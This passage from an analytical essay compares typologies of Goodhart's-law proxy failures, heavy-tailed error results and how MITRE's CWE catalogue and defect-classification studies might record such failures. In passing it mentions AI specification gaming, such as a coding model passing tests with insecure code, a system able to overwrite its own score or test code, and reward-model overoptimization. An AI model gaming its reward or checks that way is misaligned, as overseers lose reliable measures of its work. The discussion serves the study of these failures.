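Accidental steering is the most interesting of the five for a catalogue because it needs no adversary. In Manheim's model, no agent can raise the metric far enough alone to reverse its relationship with the goal, but together they do. Say that a school's scores stop reflecting learning once pupils do more than 5 hours of drill a week, and three teachers each add 2 hours. Any two would be harmless, but all three bring the total to 6. A cataloguer using the original list could file this as extremal, but that would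 hide what the head teacher most needs to know, that no single teacher went too far and that they should have talked to each other. The dimension for parties therefore needs another value, for several agents acting without coordination.

Manheim calls both his lists complete but doesn't prove it, and he attaches caveats to the second, which mostly covers failures between two parties and leaves out feedback loops in which a system's output helps to validate its own metric. For instance, police go where a model predicts crime, find more crime because they are there, and then train the model on the result. The causal form seems to cover this example, since the regulator's action raises recorded crime even if crime itself doesn't rise.

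Manheim also suggests in the reply that the distinction between selection and control, which Abram Demski had drawn in *Selection vs Control*, might clarify where the regressional form ends and the extremal form begins. A selection process chooses between explicitly given possibilities, and the quality of each doesn't depend on which others the process looked at before. A heat-seeking missile, which is a control process, steers by its sensor readings and can't go back and try another path.

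The distinction between selection and control helps more with the causal form than with the two Manheim had in mind. Pure selection can't produce a causal failure because it changes nothing, whereas any action by a controller might. But someone who selects from a list can be misled by both luck and a changed relationship in the same choice, and knowing that she was selecting doesn't help tell them apart. Selection in practice also isn't always pure. An agency that test-launches enough rockets to compare designs may leave so much debris in orbit that it changes the conditions for later tests.

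### A division into nine causes

In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz presents a rival scheme from the research group Convergence Analysis and credits the ideas to a colleague, Justin. The scheme aims to categorize the causes completely, whereas Garrabrant claimed only "(at least) four" forms.

The scheme uses causal diagrams, which have a point for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable helps to determine another. Each variable's value is a function of the variables that point to it and its own random component. The regulator acts on an intervention variable, which affects the target, and the target affects the measure. She can be wrong about the arrows (structure), the functions, or the distributions of the random components (randomness).

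The other dimension is the reason she was wrong. In a learning failure, her diagram was false from the start. In a transfer failure, it was true when she learned it and out of date when she acted. In a non-interference failure, it would still have been true if her own action had not upset it. Here is one school example for each of the nine cells:

| | Learning | Transfer | Non-interference |
|---|---|---|---|
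| Structure | The head thinks confidence causes learning, when learning causes confidence | Scores depended on the exam alone until the board added coursework | Her prizes create a trade in leaked papers |
| Function | She thinks every extra hour of study helps equally, but the benefit shrinks | The benefit was constant under the old syllabus and shrinks under the new one | The benefit was constant until she doubled the timetable and wore the pupils out |
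| Randomness | She thinks marking errors are all small, but a few are huge | Errors were small until the board hired careless clerks | Errors were small until her extra entries overworked the clerks |

There is a decent argument that the classes are complete. A causal diagram contains only arrows, functions and random components, so a regulator who has all three right and calculates correctly knows which action is best on average. If she picks another action, she must have one of the three wrong. The weak point is the assumption that she calculates correctly. Mateusz puts some calculation errors under function, but a regulator who has every function right and gets the sum wrong has made a different kind of mistake.

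A coder could also settle overlaps by recording whichever error comes first in the natural order of structure, function and randomness. A regulator can't get a function right without knowing which variables enter into it, and she needs the function, more or less, before she can judge the randomness. The post's examples don't always follow this order. For instance, the old belief that a little alcohol is better for health than none arose partly because many teetotallers used to drink heavily. The post lists this under function, but the mistake was to overlook a variable, past drinking, that affects both present drinking and health, which makes it an error of structure.

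Three of the nine cells are doubtful. Mateusz concedes that a non-interference failure is, "in a strict sense", impossible, since nobody can change a causal diagram by setting the value of a variable in it. If the head's prizes led to leaked papers, a correct diagram would have had an arrow from prizes to leaks, so hers was already wrong when she learned it. The failures in the right-hand column then belong in the left-hand one. The separate column may still be useful in practice, because a regulator whose own action caused the trouble can undo that action.

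The scheme is complete under Mateusz's definition of failure but incomplete under Manheim and Garrabrant's. Mateusz counts a result as a failure only if it disappoints the regulator and she sees afterwards that she should have acted differently. The head who picks the pupil with a score of 4 may be disappointed, but with normal noise she would pick the same pupil again, so most regressional cases don't qualify. Mateusz also holds that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding causes, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant say that a causal failure can occur without uncertainty or mistake, as with the windmills that slow the wind.

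The classification also covers many errors that have nothing to do with proxies. The examples under function include the belief that planets move in circles, which Kepler corrected, and an early estimate of how metabolism grows with body mass. People who held these beliefs were wrong about a function but were not optimizing a measure. Howard and Longstaff's complaint that some attack schemes cover nearly everything and give little insight applies here too.

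Even so, the nine cells reveal two gaps in the four forms. When the exam board changes its syllabus, scores can stop tracking what the head cares about, even though she has not pushed harder for high scores, changed anything herself or faced an adversary. This is a transfer failure, and it fits none of the four forms unless "noise" is defined broadly enough to include it. Manheim and Garrabrant can leave it out because they define a Goodhart effect as one that optimization causes, but a catalogue of proxy divergences should include it.

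The other gap is that the definitions don't cover a proxy that never worked. In the room-navigation example, nobody had observed that high reward went with good navigation, so there was no relationship to collapse. In Mateusz's scheme, this example is a learning failure.

His attempt to place the four forms in the scheme supports the split between how a proxy fails and who makes it fail. He puts the causal form under structure and treats the extremal form as a special case of a functional error. He explains the adversarial form as a change in the environment between learning and acting, which is a column in the scheme rather than a row. The regressional form fits less well, because he represents it as a direct arrow from the regulator's act to the measure, bypassing the target. Drilling pupils has the same arrow, but Manheim and Garrabrant classify it as causal.

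### When noise alone is enough

*Some Comments* also argues that the regressional form isn't an instance of Goodhart's law. Suppose players' average ability rises with height across the whole range. Then height is no worse a guide at seven feet than at six, so it hasn't, in the law's popular wording, "ceased to be a good measure". The law would cover the regressional form only if it were defined as the observation that optimizing an imperfect proxy often fails to optimize the goal, which seems too obvious to need a name. The writer prefers a definition that counts only failures beyond the unavoidable error from imperfect correlation. He grants that the correlation usually shrinks within a narrow range of the proxy, but doubts that Garrabrant meant this.

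The objection is fair for normal noise, and a catalogue might reasonably list such cases as overestimates instead of failures. But the objection doesn't hold for other kinds of noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang kept the model M = G + noise, with the noise independent of the goal, and changed only the distributions.

In their mildest departure from the normal case, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential, meaning that its tail shrinks by a constant factor with each equal step. If the noise averages 0.1, selecting the top 10% by proxy gives an expected goal of 0.9, and so does selecting the top 0.1%. An exponential variable that has passed a threshold overshoots it by the same average amount however high the threshold is, so beyond this point a higher score gives no further information about the goal. The regulator therefore neither gains nor loses by selecting more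 strictly.

With noise that follows a power law, the average overshoot grows with the amount of noise a candidate needs to pass. If the density of the noise falls as 1/x⁴ and the passing score is 3, a candidate with a goal value of 1 needs noise of at least 2, and those who pass score 4 on average. A candidate with a goal value of 0 needs noise of at least 3, and those who pass score 4.5 on average. The worse candidates in the selected group therefore tend to have higher scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the correlation between goal and proxy in this group can drop to about −1/2, even when the noise is tiny compared with the spread of the goal.

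If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on whether the goal or the noise has the thicker tail. If the goal does, the correlation within the selected group tends to 1, and the proxy gets better the harder one optimizes it. If the noise does, the correlation turns negative, though this may happen only under very strong selection. In one setting it happened only when selection reached about one in four million, so a regulator who tested the proxy on a million candidates would not have seen the problem.

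Kwa and colleagues give conditions that don't depend on particular curves. If the error is independent of the goal and has a light enough tail, and the goal has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the expected goal without limit. They use "catastrophic" for the case already described, in which a heavier-tailed error makes selection useless in the limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains the difference with two variables that have the same distribution and a very large sum. If they are normal, each contributes about half of the sum, but if they are heavy-tailed, one of them contributes nearly all of it, and it is equally likely to be either. A regulator who selects on the sum of goal and error is in the same position, except that the error becomes more likely to be the main contributor as its tail gets heavier than the goal's.

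Selection can do harm in the limit, rather than just fail to help, only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail thickens as the goal's value falls. The highest proxy values then come from the worst states, and the goal's expected value falls without bound.

Majka and El-Mhamdi found that heavier-tailed errors are not always worse when the error and the goal are dependent. In their example, the goal is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, and large errors tend to accompany small goal values. At a threshold of 100, the expected goal is about 1/10,000 if the density of the error falls as 1/x³, but about 1/1,000,000 if it falls as 1/x⁴, which is the lighter tail. A very large error is rarer with the lighter tail, and when one occurs it is a stronger sign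 that the goal is close to zero.

| Goal | Error | Expected goal as selection gets stricter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Rises without limit | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to its average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
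| Exponential | Power law, large where the goal is small | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Negative, with exponential losses | Power law, with a thicker tail where the goal is worse | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

A catalogue should describe these outcomes in words because the published names conflict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the third row "strong" because the correlation turns negative. It is "weak" under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions, because "strong" requires the goal to fall to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "benign" for the first row. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "benign" when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, which includes cases that Majka and El-Mhamdi class as having no Goodhart effect.

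The first three rows are all regressional if the form means independent noise, but they call for different remedies, and a reader could not tell from the label alone which case she had. In the first, the regulator should keep choosing the highest proxy value, in the second she can stop whenever she likes, and in the third she has to stop in time. She could also cap the proxy so that no error can be huge, which works when large values carry no useful information. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping backfires when the goal itself has a heavy tail. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to care about enormous gains or losses.

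Dependent errors make the regressional form harder to distinguish from the extremal form. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown. The proxy underestimated this drift. They sampled 100,000 versions of the algorithm and found a correlation of 0.8 between goal and proxy. The version with the best proxy score, 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, while another version scored 56,539 on the goal.

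These labels are hard to assign even when every equation is given. The discrepancy looked like heavy-tailed noise, but it came from a wrong assumption whose effect varied with the version, which suggests the extremal form. The failure is about an algorithm that changes its user, but the sampling test rules out the causal form because the researchers only chose among versions.

For real systems, the shape of the errors has to be inferred. Kwa and colleagues note that in earlier research, true performance fell as reward models were optimized harder. That shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that they aren't independent. To test for light tails, they scored 30,000 random sequences of text fragments with the larger of their two reward models. One plot might indicate a heavy tail, while another measure fitted a light one. They leaned towards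 light partly because 16,000 sequences written by a language model gave a clearer result. A coder working from an incident report will seldom have such data, so a catalogue that records the tail of the errors would also need to accept "unknown" as a value.

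## How software catalogues are built, and where the four forms would fit

A catalogue of proxy failures might record each failure's form, the tail of its error distribution, and the party responsible. Its designers would have to decide where each of these facts goes, and maintainers of software catalogues have made such decisions for decades.

MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* traces CWE to an earlier list called PLOVER, whose compilers started from examples, grouping more than 1,500 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities under about 290 types of flaw. The same mistake often caused holes in unrelated products, and once someone had described it, other programmers could look for it in their own code. Garrabrant instead started with models of how a proxy can fail and then looked for examples, so his four forms may not match the kinds of flaw that a search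 through real cases would find.

### From pillar to variant

Suppose a website offers a calculator that passes whatever visitors type to a function that runs any text as code, called eval in several programming languages. The function returns 4 if a visitor types 2 + 2, but it may also delete files if a visitor types a command to do so.

CWE describes this mistake at four levels of detail:

| Level | Entry | The mistake |
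|---|---|---|
| Pillar | Improper Neutralization (707) | The program doesn't make sure that data is well formed and safe before passing it on |
| Class | Injection (74) | It passes on text containing parts that the next component will treat as instructions |
| Base | Code Injection (94) | Those parts can change program code that the software is putting together |
| Variant | Eval Injection (95) | The text goes to a function such as eval |

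A developer who learns that her program has eval injection can search the code for eval and replace it with something that only does arithmetic, but she won't know where to start if she learns only that it has a neutralization problem. MITRE expects a base entry, unlike most classes, to have enough detail for specific methods of detection and prevention. More specific levels also tend to describe a flaw by more dimensions. A class typically uses one or two, such as behaviour and resource, and a variant uses three to five.

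In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one* (2026), Alec Summers, MITRE's project lead for CWE, says that people who report vulnerabilities are choosing base and variant entries more often. He considers this progress because these lower-level entries give engineers something to act on. He says newcomers still struggle to tell a weakness from a vulnerability and sometimes choose an entry based on what happened instead of the condition that allowed it.

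CWE also has groupings, which are easy to confuse with pillars because both sit at the top of a hierarchy. A grouping collects weaknesses that have something in common, such as cryptography or password handling, but it doesn't describe a programmer's mistake, as the pillar "improper neutralization" does. Since 2019, MITRE has discouraged people from giving a grouping as the cause of a vulnerability. It prohibits this outright for its current AI groupings, and lists "frequent misuse" among its reasons.

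The four forms fit this rule poorly, because "noise" and "another agent" are not mistakes. If the regressional form only means that a set of failures had noise in common, it is a grouping, and CWE's rules would not allow it as a root cause.

### Chains and composites

Some vulnerabilities need more than one weakness. In a chain, one weakness leads to the next. Suppose a program has to store 1,073,741,825 records of 4 bytes each and multiplies the two numbers to calculate how much memory to reserve. The answer is 4,294,967,300, but the largest number that fits in the 32 bits set aside for it is 4,294,967,295, so the count starts again from zero and ends at 4. The program reserves 4 bytes, then writes about four billion bytes of records over whatever comes next in memory. CWE has an entry for this chain, from integer overflow to buffer overflow.

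In a composite, several weaknesses have to be present at once. Suppose a program writes to a temporary file with a guessable name, in a directory where others can create files. An attacker can create a link there in advance, with the expected name, that points to one of the victim's files. The program then overwrites that file. The attack would fail if the name were unpredictable or the directory private. MITRE classifies following such links as a composite.

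MITRE also marks whether a weakness can exist on its own (primary) or only when another is present (resultant). The same weakness can be primary in one product and resultant in another. In the memory example, the arithmetic error is primary and the overwriting is resultant, so the developer should fix the arithmetic.

### What version 5.0 changed

Until recently, the dimensions of a weakness were only implicit in the wording of its entry. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026, together with Schema 8.0, the specification of which fields an entry can have. An entry can now list its dimensions in a field of their own, where software can search for them. The announcement gives behaviour, resource, technology type and property as examples. A test file that MITRE (2026) prepared for the draft schema contains this sample entry:

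| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | Improper Access Control |
| Level | Pillar |
| Description | The product doesn't properly keep unauthorized parties away from a resource |
| Behavior-Type | Access Control |
| Behavior-Property | Improper |

A third label, Resource-Type, appears elsewhere in the file. Separating the labels is useful when two entries are closely related, though it seems unnecessary for a pillar, whose name already contains both values. A relationship between two entries can now list the dimensions on which they differ. For example, OS Command Injection is a narrower version of Command Injection, and the two differ in resource because the command is one for the operating system.

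MITRE also added a relationship called "Overlaps" for entries that cover some of the same flaws. It works in both directions, unlike the older "CanAlsoBe", which marks a weakness that someone could see as another in the right context. The xterm flaw, which looked like three different mistakes from three points of view, shows why both relationships would be useful in a catalogue. MITRE expects overlaps to be uncommon, but they are routine among the four forms.

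The last relevant change is to the lifecycle phases, which record when a weakness enters a product and when a developer can detect it. The old phases came from conventional software, so Schema 8.0 allows separate lists for AI and for hardware. The test file includes "Prompting" as an AI phase, with a warning that the phases might change before release. A catalogue of proxy failures would need phases such as reward choice, training and evaluation. The weakness enters when someone chooses a reward that measures the wrong thing, even if nobody notices until evaluation. An entry can now list several phases for introduction and for detection.

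When fields are added, tools written for the old format need changes before they can read the new one. In the meantime, MITRE is publishing parallel releases in the old format, where some of the new information appears only as notes or in reduced form.

### CWE's entries on AI

In version 4.20, of April 2026, MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, grouping number 1446, had four members:

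- a recognition system that doesn't handle inputs altered to fool it (1039)
- a product that doesn't adequately check the output of a generative model (1426)
- a prompt built so that the model can't tell the user's text from the developer's instructions (1427)
- settings for running a model that produce too many erroneous or unexpected outputs (1434)

The wider view, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, contained 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in CWE. The other 13 are ordinary software flaws, such as path traversal and eval injection, that also occur in AI products. Three of the four weaknesses above also appear in the view's other grouping, which MITRE describes as general flaws frequent in software without any AI. Groupings are evidently loose, which supports the rule against using one as a root cause.

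None of the 17 entries is about a flawed objective or metric. The weakness in recognition systems comes closest to a Goodhart form. For example, someone could put stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera reads it as a speed limit. The classifier's label is the proxy, the actual sign is the goal, and an agent with other aims has made them differ, which fits the adversarial form. The entry on unchecked output also comes close because it refers to what the developer intended, but its remedy is to inspect what the model produces, which doesn't require changing the reward used to train the model.

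MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* has 956 weaknesses and still includes the AI view. Its nine new groupings all concern secure coding in Python, and the AI-specific change that MITRE announced was the list of phases. MITRE added sixteen weaknesses and describes only one of them at length in the announcement, Hardware Simulation/Synthesis Mismatch (1461). It has nothing to do with AI but is surprisingly close to a proxy failure. Engineers test a chip design in simulation, then convert the design into a circuit, which may behave differently in ways that affect security. The simulation is a proxy for the circuit. CWE can evidently include a weakness that consists of a relationship between two things, provided that the relationship stays fixed. Running the simulation more often doesn't increase the mismatch between a particular design and its circuit, although an engineer who kept revising the design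 until the simulation looked good might well end up with a worse mismatch.

In a note on research gaps attached to the AI grouping in version 4.20, MITRE said that common attacks on AI were still hard to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses. Much of the recent research had concentrated on the attacks or on describing how AI systems work. MITRE also explained that CWE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether the behaviour comes from design, code, configuration or data. Under that policy, it doesn't matter whether a model learned the behaviour or a programmer wrote it. According to MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs*, a working group on AI is responsible for finding and fixing gaps, so a proposal for an entry on flawed objectives could be sent to that group.

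The bigger obstacle is CWE's purpose, since MITRE defines a weakness by how it could help an adversary. The block-stacking arm had no adversary, and a regressional failure involves only the person making the choice. CWE does make some allowance for indirect weaknesses, which are quality problems that make security flaws easier to introduce or harder to detect. Rewarding a coding model for passing tests might qualify if the model learned to write insecure code that passes them. Most proxy failures would not qualify and would need a separate catalogue based on CWE's structure.

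### One flaw can produce all four forms

Before borrowing the structure, we should check that a Goodhart form is the kind of thing it can hold. Suppose a teacher marks essays with a program that counts words. Her pupils normally write 300 to 1,000 words, and within that range longer essays tend to be better, so the word count is a crude but usable proxy for quality.

She picks the longest of 30 essays. It is better than average but not as good as its length suggested, which is a regressional failure. Then she runs the program on an archive of 100,000 essays and picks the longest, which has 9,000 words. Essays of that length ramble, so this failure is extremal. The failure is causal if she pads every essay with 200 words of filler herself, and adversarial if she announces a prize for the highest mark and the pupils add the filler.

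The program is identical in all four cases. A catalogue like CWE would have a single entry for it, perhaps "Score Measures Length Instead of Quality", and the entry would be accurate even before anyone used the score to select anything. Which of the four forms of Goodhart's law applies depends on how hard someone selects, whether they intervene, and who they are.

Whether a software weakness does harm depends on circumstances, but the weakness keeps its name whatever the attacker does. A missing check on the length of an input does no harm until somebody sends a long one, and MITRE's definition allows for this by saying that a weakness matters under the proper conditions. The developer has the same missing length check whether the attacker sends a thousand characters or a million. In contrast, the teacher's proxy failure changed from one form to another when the teacher moved from 30 essays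 to 100,000.

The contrast is somewhat less clear for trained systems. A laboratory that trains a model for longer on the same reward gets a different model, and under CWE's policy on learned behaviour, the new model could have a weakness that the old one lacked. The reward and the model are then separate products to describe, and only the model has changed. A report that gives "extremal" as the root cause doesn't identify which of the two needs repair.

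The same form can also come from very different flaws. A school where the head teacher can overwrite marks and a school that drills its pupils on past exam papers both have causal failures. The first should restrict access to the marks, and the second probably needs new exam questions.

### Recording the fix or the sequence of errors

Some schemes classify software flaws by their attributes rather than by named weaknesses. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege et al., 1992) describes an IBM system for sorting the defects that programmers find while developing a product. The system is called orthogonal because each attribute gives a separate coordinate, like an axis of a graph. One attribute, the defect type, depends on the fix. It is "checking" if the programmer added a missing check and "function" if she had to redesign a feature. Another attribute, the trigger, is the condition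 that exposed the defect.

An ordering system might work with 50 orders at a time but crash with 5,000 because nobody checked whether a list was full. The defect's type is checking, and its trigger is heavy load. A manager can count types and triggers separately. Many function defects late in testing suggest that the team started coding before the design was ready, while defects that appear only under heavy load suggest that earlier tests didn't stress the system enough.

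This design is attractive for proxies because optimization pressure clearly fits as a trigger. The flaw in the teacher's marking program could have one type, according to what she changed in the program, and different triggers for the search through 30 essays and the search through 100,000. The four forms combine type and trigger. "Extremal" means both that the old relationship stopped holding and that somebody pushed the proxy far enough for this to matter.

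A type defined by the fix also always tells the reader something about the remedy, which is one of the five requirements for a dimension. However, a case has no type until somebody repairs it, and the type then depends on which repair they chose. The teacher could replace the word count with a human marker, cap the mark at 1,000 words, or stop telling pupils how the program works. A fix-based scheme would probably give the same flaw a different type for each of these repairs. Programmers can also choose among fixes, but they usually fix the defects they find, whereas many published cases of specification gaming end with the discovery.

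Irena Bojanova of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took another approach in the Bugs Framework. It describes a weakness by a cause, an operation and a consequence, and the consequence of one weakness becomes the cause of the next. Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, is a good illustration. A user could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The server returned as many bytes as the user had claimed, including whatever private data lay next to the message in memory. In simplified form:

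| Cause | Operation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing code | Verify the claimed length | A length that doesn't match the message |
| Wrong length | Position the pointer that marks where to read | A pointer that can run past the end of the message |
| Pointer past the end | Read | The server reads private data |

The sequence starts with a bug, which is a mistake in the code or the specification, and the later causes are faults that result from it. A developer who adds the missing check stops the whole sequence.

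The essay program partly fits this layout. The specification uses length in place of quality (cause), the program marks the essay (operation), and a long, bad essay gets a high mark (consequence). That misleading mark then becomes a cause when the teacher selects an essay (operation) and ends up with a poor one (consequence). But the sequence is the same whether the teacher selects from 30 essays or 100,000, because the framework records the type of operation and not how strong the selection was. A regressional failure may also have no bug to start the sequence. If the teacher had used the best measure available and still picked an essay that scored well by luck, there would be no mistake in the code or the specification.

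### The forms as catalogue entries

The most direct way to use the forms would be to make each one an entry. To follow MITRE's naming rule, the names would have to describe a flaw and leave out both the attack and the result. They might look like this:

| Form | Possible entry | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection on a Single Noisy Measurement | This can be the best choice available |
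| Extremal | Optimization Outside the Range in Which the Proxy Was Checked | The same reward can be inside the range in one training run and outside it in the next |
| Causal | Proxy Can Change Without the Goal | This is true of almost any proxy unless the entry specifies who can change it and how |
| Adversarial | Proxy Exposed to Parties with Other Goals | The name doesn't tell the reader what those parties can do |

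Giving each form its own entry would separate the conflicting advice for the regressional and extremal forms. Each entry could also list a detection method, such as the sampling test for the causal form.

The entries would be very abstract, though, at the level of a class or even a pillar, and MITRE has found that engineers get more from the lower levels. A base entry under the causal form might be "Test Code Writable by the System Under Test", which is useful, but a reader could understand it and act on it without having heard of Goodhart. The forms would then serve mainly as headings above the entries that people use, and they would be awkward in that role because the word-count flaw belongs under all four. CWE lets a weakness have several parents but can mark only one as primary within each view, and there is no good reason to prefer any of the four here.

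### The forms as links in a chain

Treating the forms as steps would avoid having to choose one per case. Suppose the teacher pads her pupils' essays past 3,000 words, where more words make an essay worse. Her padding is the causal step, and it leads to the extremal one by pushing length into a range where its relationship to quality is different. A coder who records both steps in order also shows the teacher where to stop. If she had stopped at 1,000 words, the filler would have been useless but would not have made the essays worse.

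The adversarial form works better as a composite. The prize leads to a failure only if the pupils want something other than good essays, know how the program gives marks, and can add words. The attack on the temporary file likewise works only if the file's name is predictable. An entry that listed the three conditions would show the teacher three places to intervene, which the word "adversarial" alone does not.

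Many mixed cases are neither chains nor composites. When the head teacher drilled her pupils and then picked a high scorer, the drilling and the luck each added 2 points to the overestimate. This isn't a chain, because the drilling didn't cause the luck, and it isn't a composite, because either one alone would have produced an error. Software catalogues have little need for a structure for errors that add up, because most vulnerabilities are either exploitable or not, whereas a proxy can be wrong by 2 points or by 4.

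The order in which Demski and Garrabrant expect the forms to appear isn't a chain either, because noise doesn't cause an intervention. To record a real chain, the coder has to know what happened first, and a finished 3,000-word essay doesn't show whether the pupil was already rambling before the teacher started to pad.

### The forms as a dimension

The remaining option is to add the form to each weakness's dimensions, alongside behaviour and resource, which looks easy under Schema 8.0. Readers could then filter for extremal failures, for example. CWE already has views that select their members automatically by filtering on an attribute.

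It would be hard to decide what to write in the field. The entry for the word-count flaw would have to list all four forms, as would the entries for many other crude measures, and a dimension with the same value almost everywhere gives the reader no information. Some weaknesses would be more selective. For instance, a score file that the system under training can overwrite points towards intervention, and listing a form could warn designers about a failure that hasn't happened yet. But in the flaws that people most often want to understand, somebody relied too heavily on a roughly correct measure, and the form is not a property of the weakness.

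It is a fact about the case. Software security has a separate record for every publicly disclosed vulnerability, and the record can point to the CWE entry for its cause. A catalogue of proxy failures could do the same, with the flaw in the entry and the form in the case record. With the form split into how the proxy failed and who was responsible, and with the pressure recorded separately, the teacher's four cases would look like this:

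| Case | Weakness | How the proxy failed | Party | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest of 30 essays | Score measures length in place of quality | Noise | Teacher | Best of 30 |
| Longest essay in the archive | The same | Different relationship at extreme values | Teacher | Best of 100,000 |
| Teacher pads the essays | The same | Intervention | Teacher | 200 words each |
| Pupils pad the essays | The same | Intervention | Pupils | The size of the prize |

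A laboratory with records like these could count its failures by weakness to decide which measures to replace. If it had to keep a measure, it could count that measure's failures by form to decide whether to select less strictly, restrict access or stop offering prizes. Recording the form would take more work than citing a CWE entry, because MITRE can write an entry once for thousands of reports to refer to, but somebody would have to work out the form for every case.

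## How consistently people assign software flaws to root causes

Two people classifying the same proxy failure by the four forms will sometimes disagree. Rejecting the four forms for a level of disagreement that software engineers accept in their own schemes would be unfair. Researchers have measured disagreement in the software schemes mostly with variants of Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), the IBM system that classifies each defect by its fix.

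### Inspectors who knew the code

The designers of ODC expected programmers to apply it consistently, since a programmer knows what she has just changed. El Emam and Wieczorek (1998) knew of no systematic check of this, so they did one in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, using records from a German company that was writing a data-analysis program of about 30,000 lines. Two people, including the code's author, inspected each piece of code. Each read it alone with a checklist, noted the defects and assigned each defect one of 11 types, such as "checking", "interface" or "documentation". They met to compare lists only after both had finished.

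Three inspectors took part, forming two pairs. One pair had 99 defects that both inspectors had found, with a κ of 0.66, and the other had 41, with a κ of 0.82. In *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, El Emam (1998) drew on other disciplines for guidelines that rate a κ below 0.4 as inadequate, above 0.6 as good and above 0.75 as excellent.

The κ of 0.82 is less reliable than it seems. About two-thirds of those 41 defects concerned documentation, which leaves only 14 for testing whether the inspectors could tell the other types apart. If both inspectors used each type about as often as the final list did, a κ of 0.82 means they agreed on 37 of the 41. Two more disagreements would have lowered κ to about 0.73.

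Selection is also a problem, because fewer than a quarter of the defects on each pair's final list were found by both inspectors, and a defect that one inspector overlooked may also be harder to classify. El Emam and Wieczorek tried to correct for this by simulating the missing labels. If an inspector had used "interface" for half of the defects that ended up as "checking", the simulation gave each "checking" defect he had missed a 50% chance of being labelled "interface". The average κ was 0.80 for the pair with 99 shared defects and 0.76 for the pair with 41, and κ almost never fell to 0.6. They regard this as a worst case because the simulated labels are guesses. But the simulation still assumes that the overlooked defects were no more confusing than the others.

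Much of the disagreement in the larger set came from two types, "assignment" and "data". The definitions of both mention declarations, the lines of code that introduce a variable, and the developers said they sometimes had trouble choosing between them. When El Emam and Wieczorek merged the two types, κ rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for one pair and stayed at 0.82 for the other. They recommended either merging the types permanently or defining "data" more clearly.

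A researcher could run the same check on the four forms by merging regressional and extremal and seeing whether κ improves. It probably would, because heavy-tailed noise is easily mistaken for a changed relationship. But clearer definitions would be better than a permanent merger, because the two forms call for different responses. The usual advice is to keep choosing the highest proxy value for a regressional failure and to stop short of it for an extremal one.

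### Students with planted defects

Results from two or three inspectors at one company can't show how a scheme works for people in general. In *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, Falessi and Cantone gave 112 second-year students 24 short pieces of code. Each piece contained one planted defect and comments that showed the fix. After six hours of training, the students had three hours to sort the defects into six ODC types.

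On average, 69% of the answers for a defect matched the most popular answer. Two students picked at random would have disagreed about 43% of the time. If all six types were equally common, this rate would give a κ of about 0.48, well below that of either pair of inspectors.

Agreement varied widely between types. For "checking" defects, 83% of answers matched the most common one, but for "algorithm" defects only 48% did. A coder can recognise a checking defect from a missing or wrong test in the code. To call something an algorithm defect, she has to judge that rewriting a procedure could fix it without a formal design change, and people can reasonably differ about that. Classifying a flaw under the extremal form requires a similar judgement, since the coder must decide what would have happened if the old relationship had continued.

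The students seldom felt unsure. They could leave a defect unclassified or give it two types, but 97% of the time they gave it exactly one. An "uncertain" box on a case record would therefore flag few disagreements, at least with coders like these.

They also agreed more on C++ code (78% matched the most popular answer) than on Java code (61%), although the trainers had emphasised Java. The students had already taken two courses that used C++, so familiarity with the language may have mattered more than extra examples of the categories. The two languages also had different defects, so the Java ones may just have been harder. Falessi and Cantone concluded that training is necessary for agreement. Their evidence comes from varying how many examples of each kind of defect the students had seen, because they left out the results of about a hundred other students who had missed some of the training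 or the course.

Falessi and Cantone also describe a 2004 experiment by Kennet Henningsson and Claes Wohlin in which eight people classified 30 faults from a repository. All eight had at least a master's degree but little experience classifying defects. Henningsson and Wohlin wanted to know whether a company could have an independent group classify its faults, and concluded that the material they provided was not good enough to get the eight to agree.

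### Insiders and outsiders

Matalonga, San Feliu and Rus, in *Automatic Defect Classification*, report a small comparison at a software company with its own list of defect categories. An expert who had helped write the list and three developers trained in it reached a Fleiss's κ, which measures agreement among more than two coders, of 0.53. With a new hire included, κ was 0.44.

Matalonga and colleagues concluded that the newcomer had no substantial effect on the group. I think averaging over pairs hides the effect. Four people make six pairs, and a fifth adds four more. If the group's κ is roughly the average over its pairs, the newcomer's average κ with the other four was only about 0.3.

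Five people who classified defects from two open-source projects were about as inconsistent. They labelled each defect's impact, another ODC attribute, which has 13 possible values such as "performance", "migration" and "usability". In The Shape of Code's *Classification of code updates* (2026), a blogger calculated their agreement from a published data set. The 95% confidence interval for κ was 0.26 to 0.29 for 962 defects from one project and 0.28 to 0.33 for 675 from the other. The blogger wasn't surprised, because some of these values take a lot of knowledge about the software to assign, and the five people, who he assumes were outsiders, had only the text of the reports.

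The same post reports much better agreement between two people who sorted 215 changes to Linux by purpose. The categories were adapting the software to new conditions, correcting a fault, improving the software in some other way, and "other". Their κ was 0.805, and 21 of their 23 disagreements were over whether a change was a correction or an improvement.

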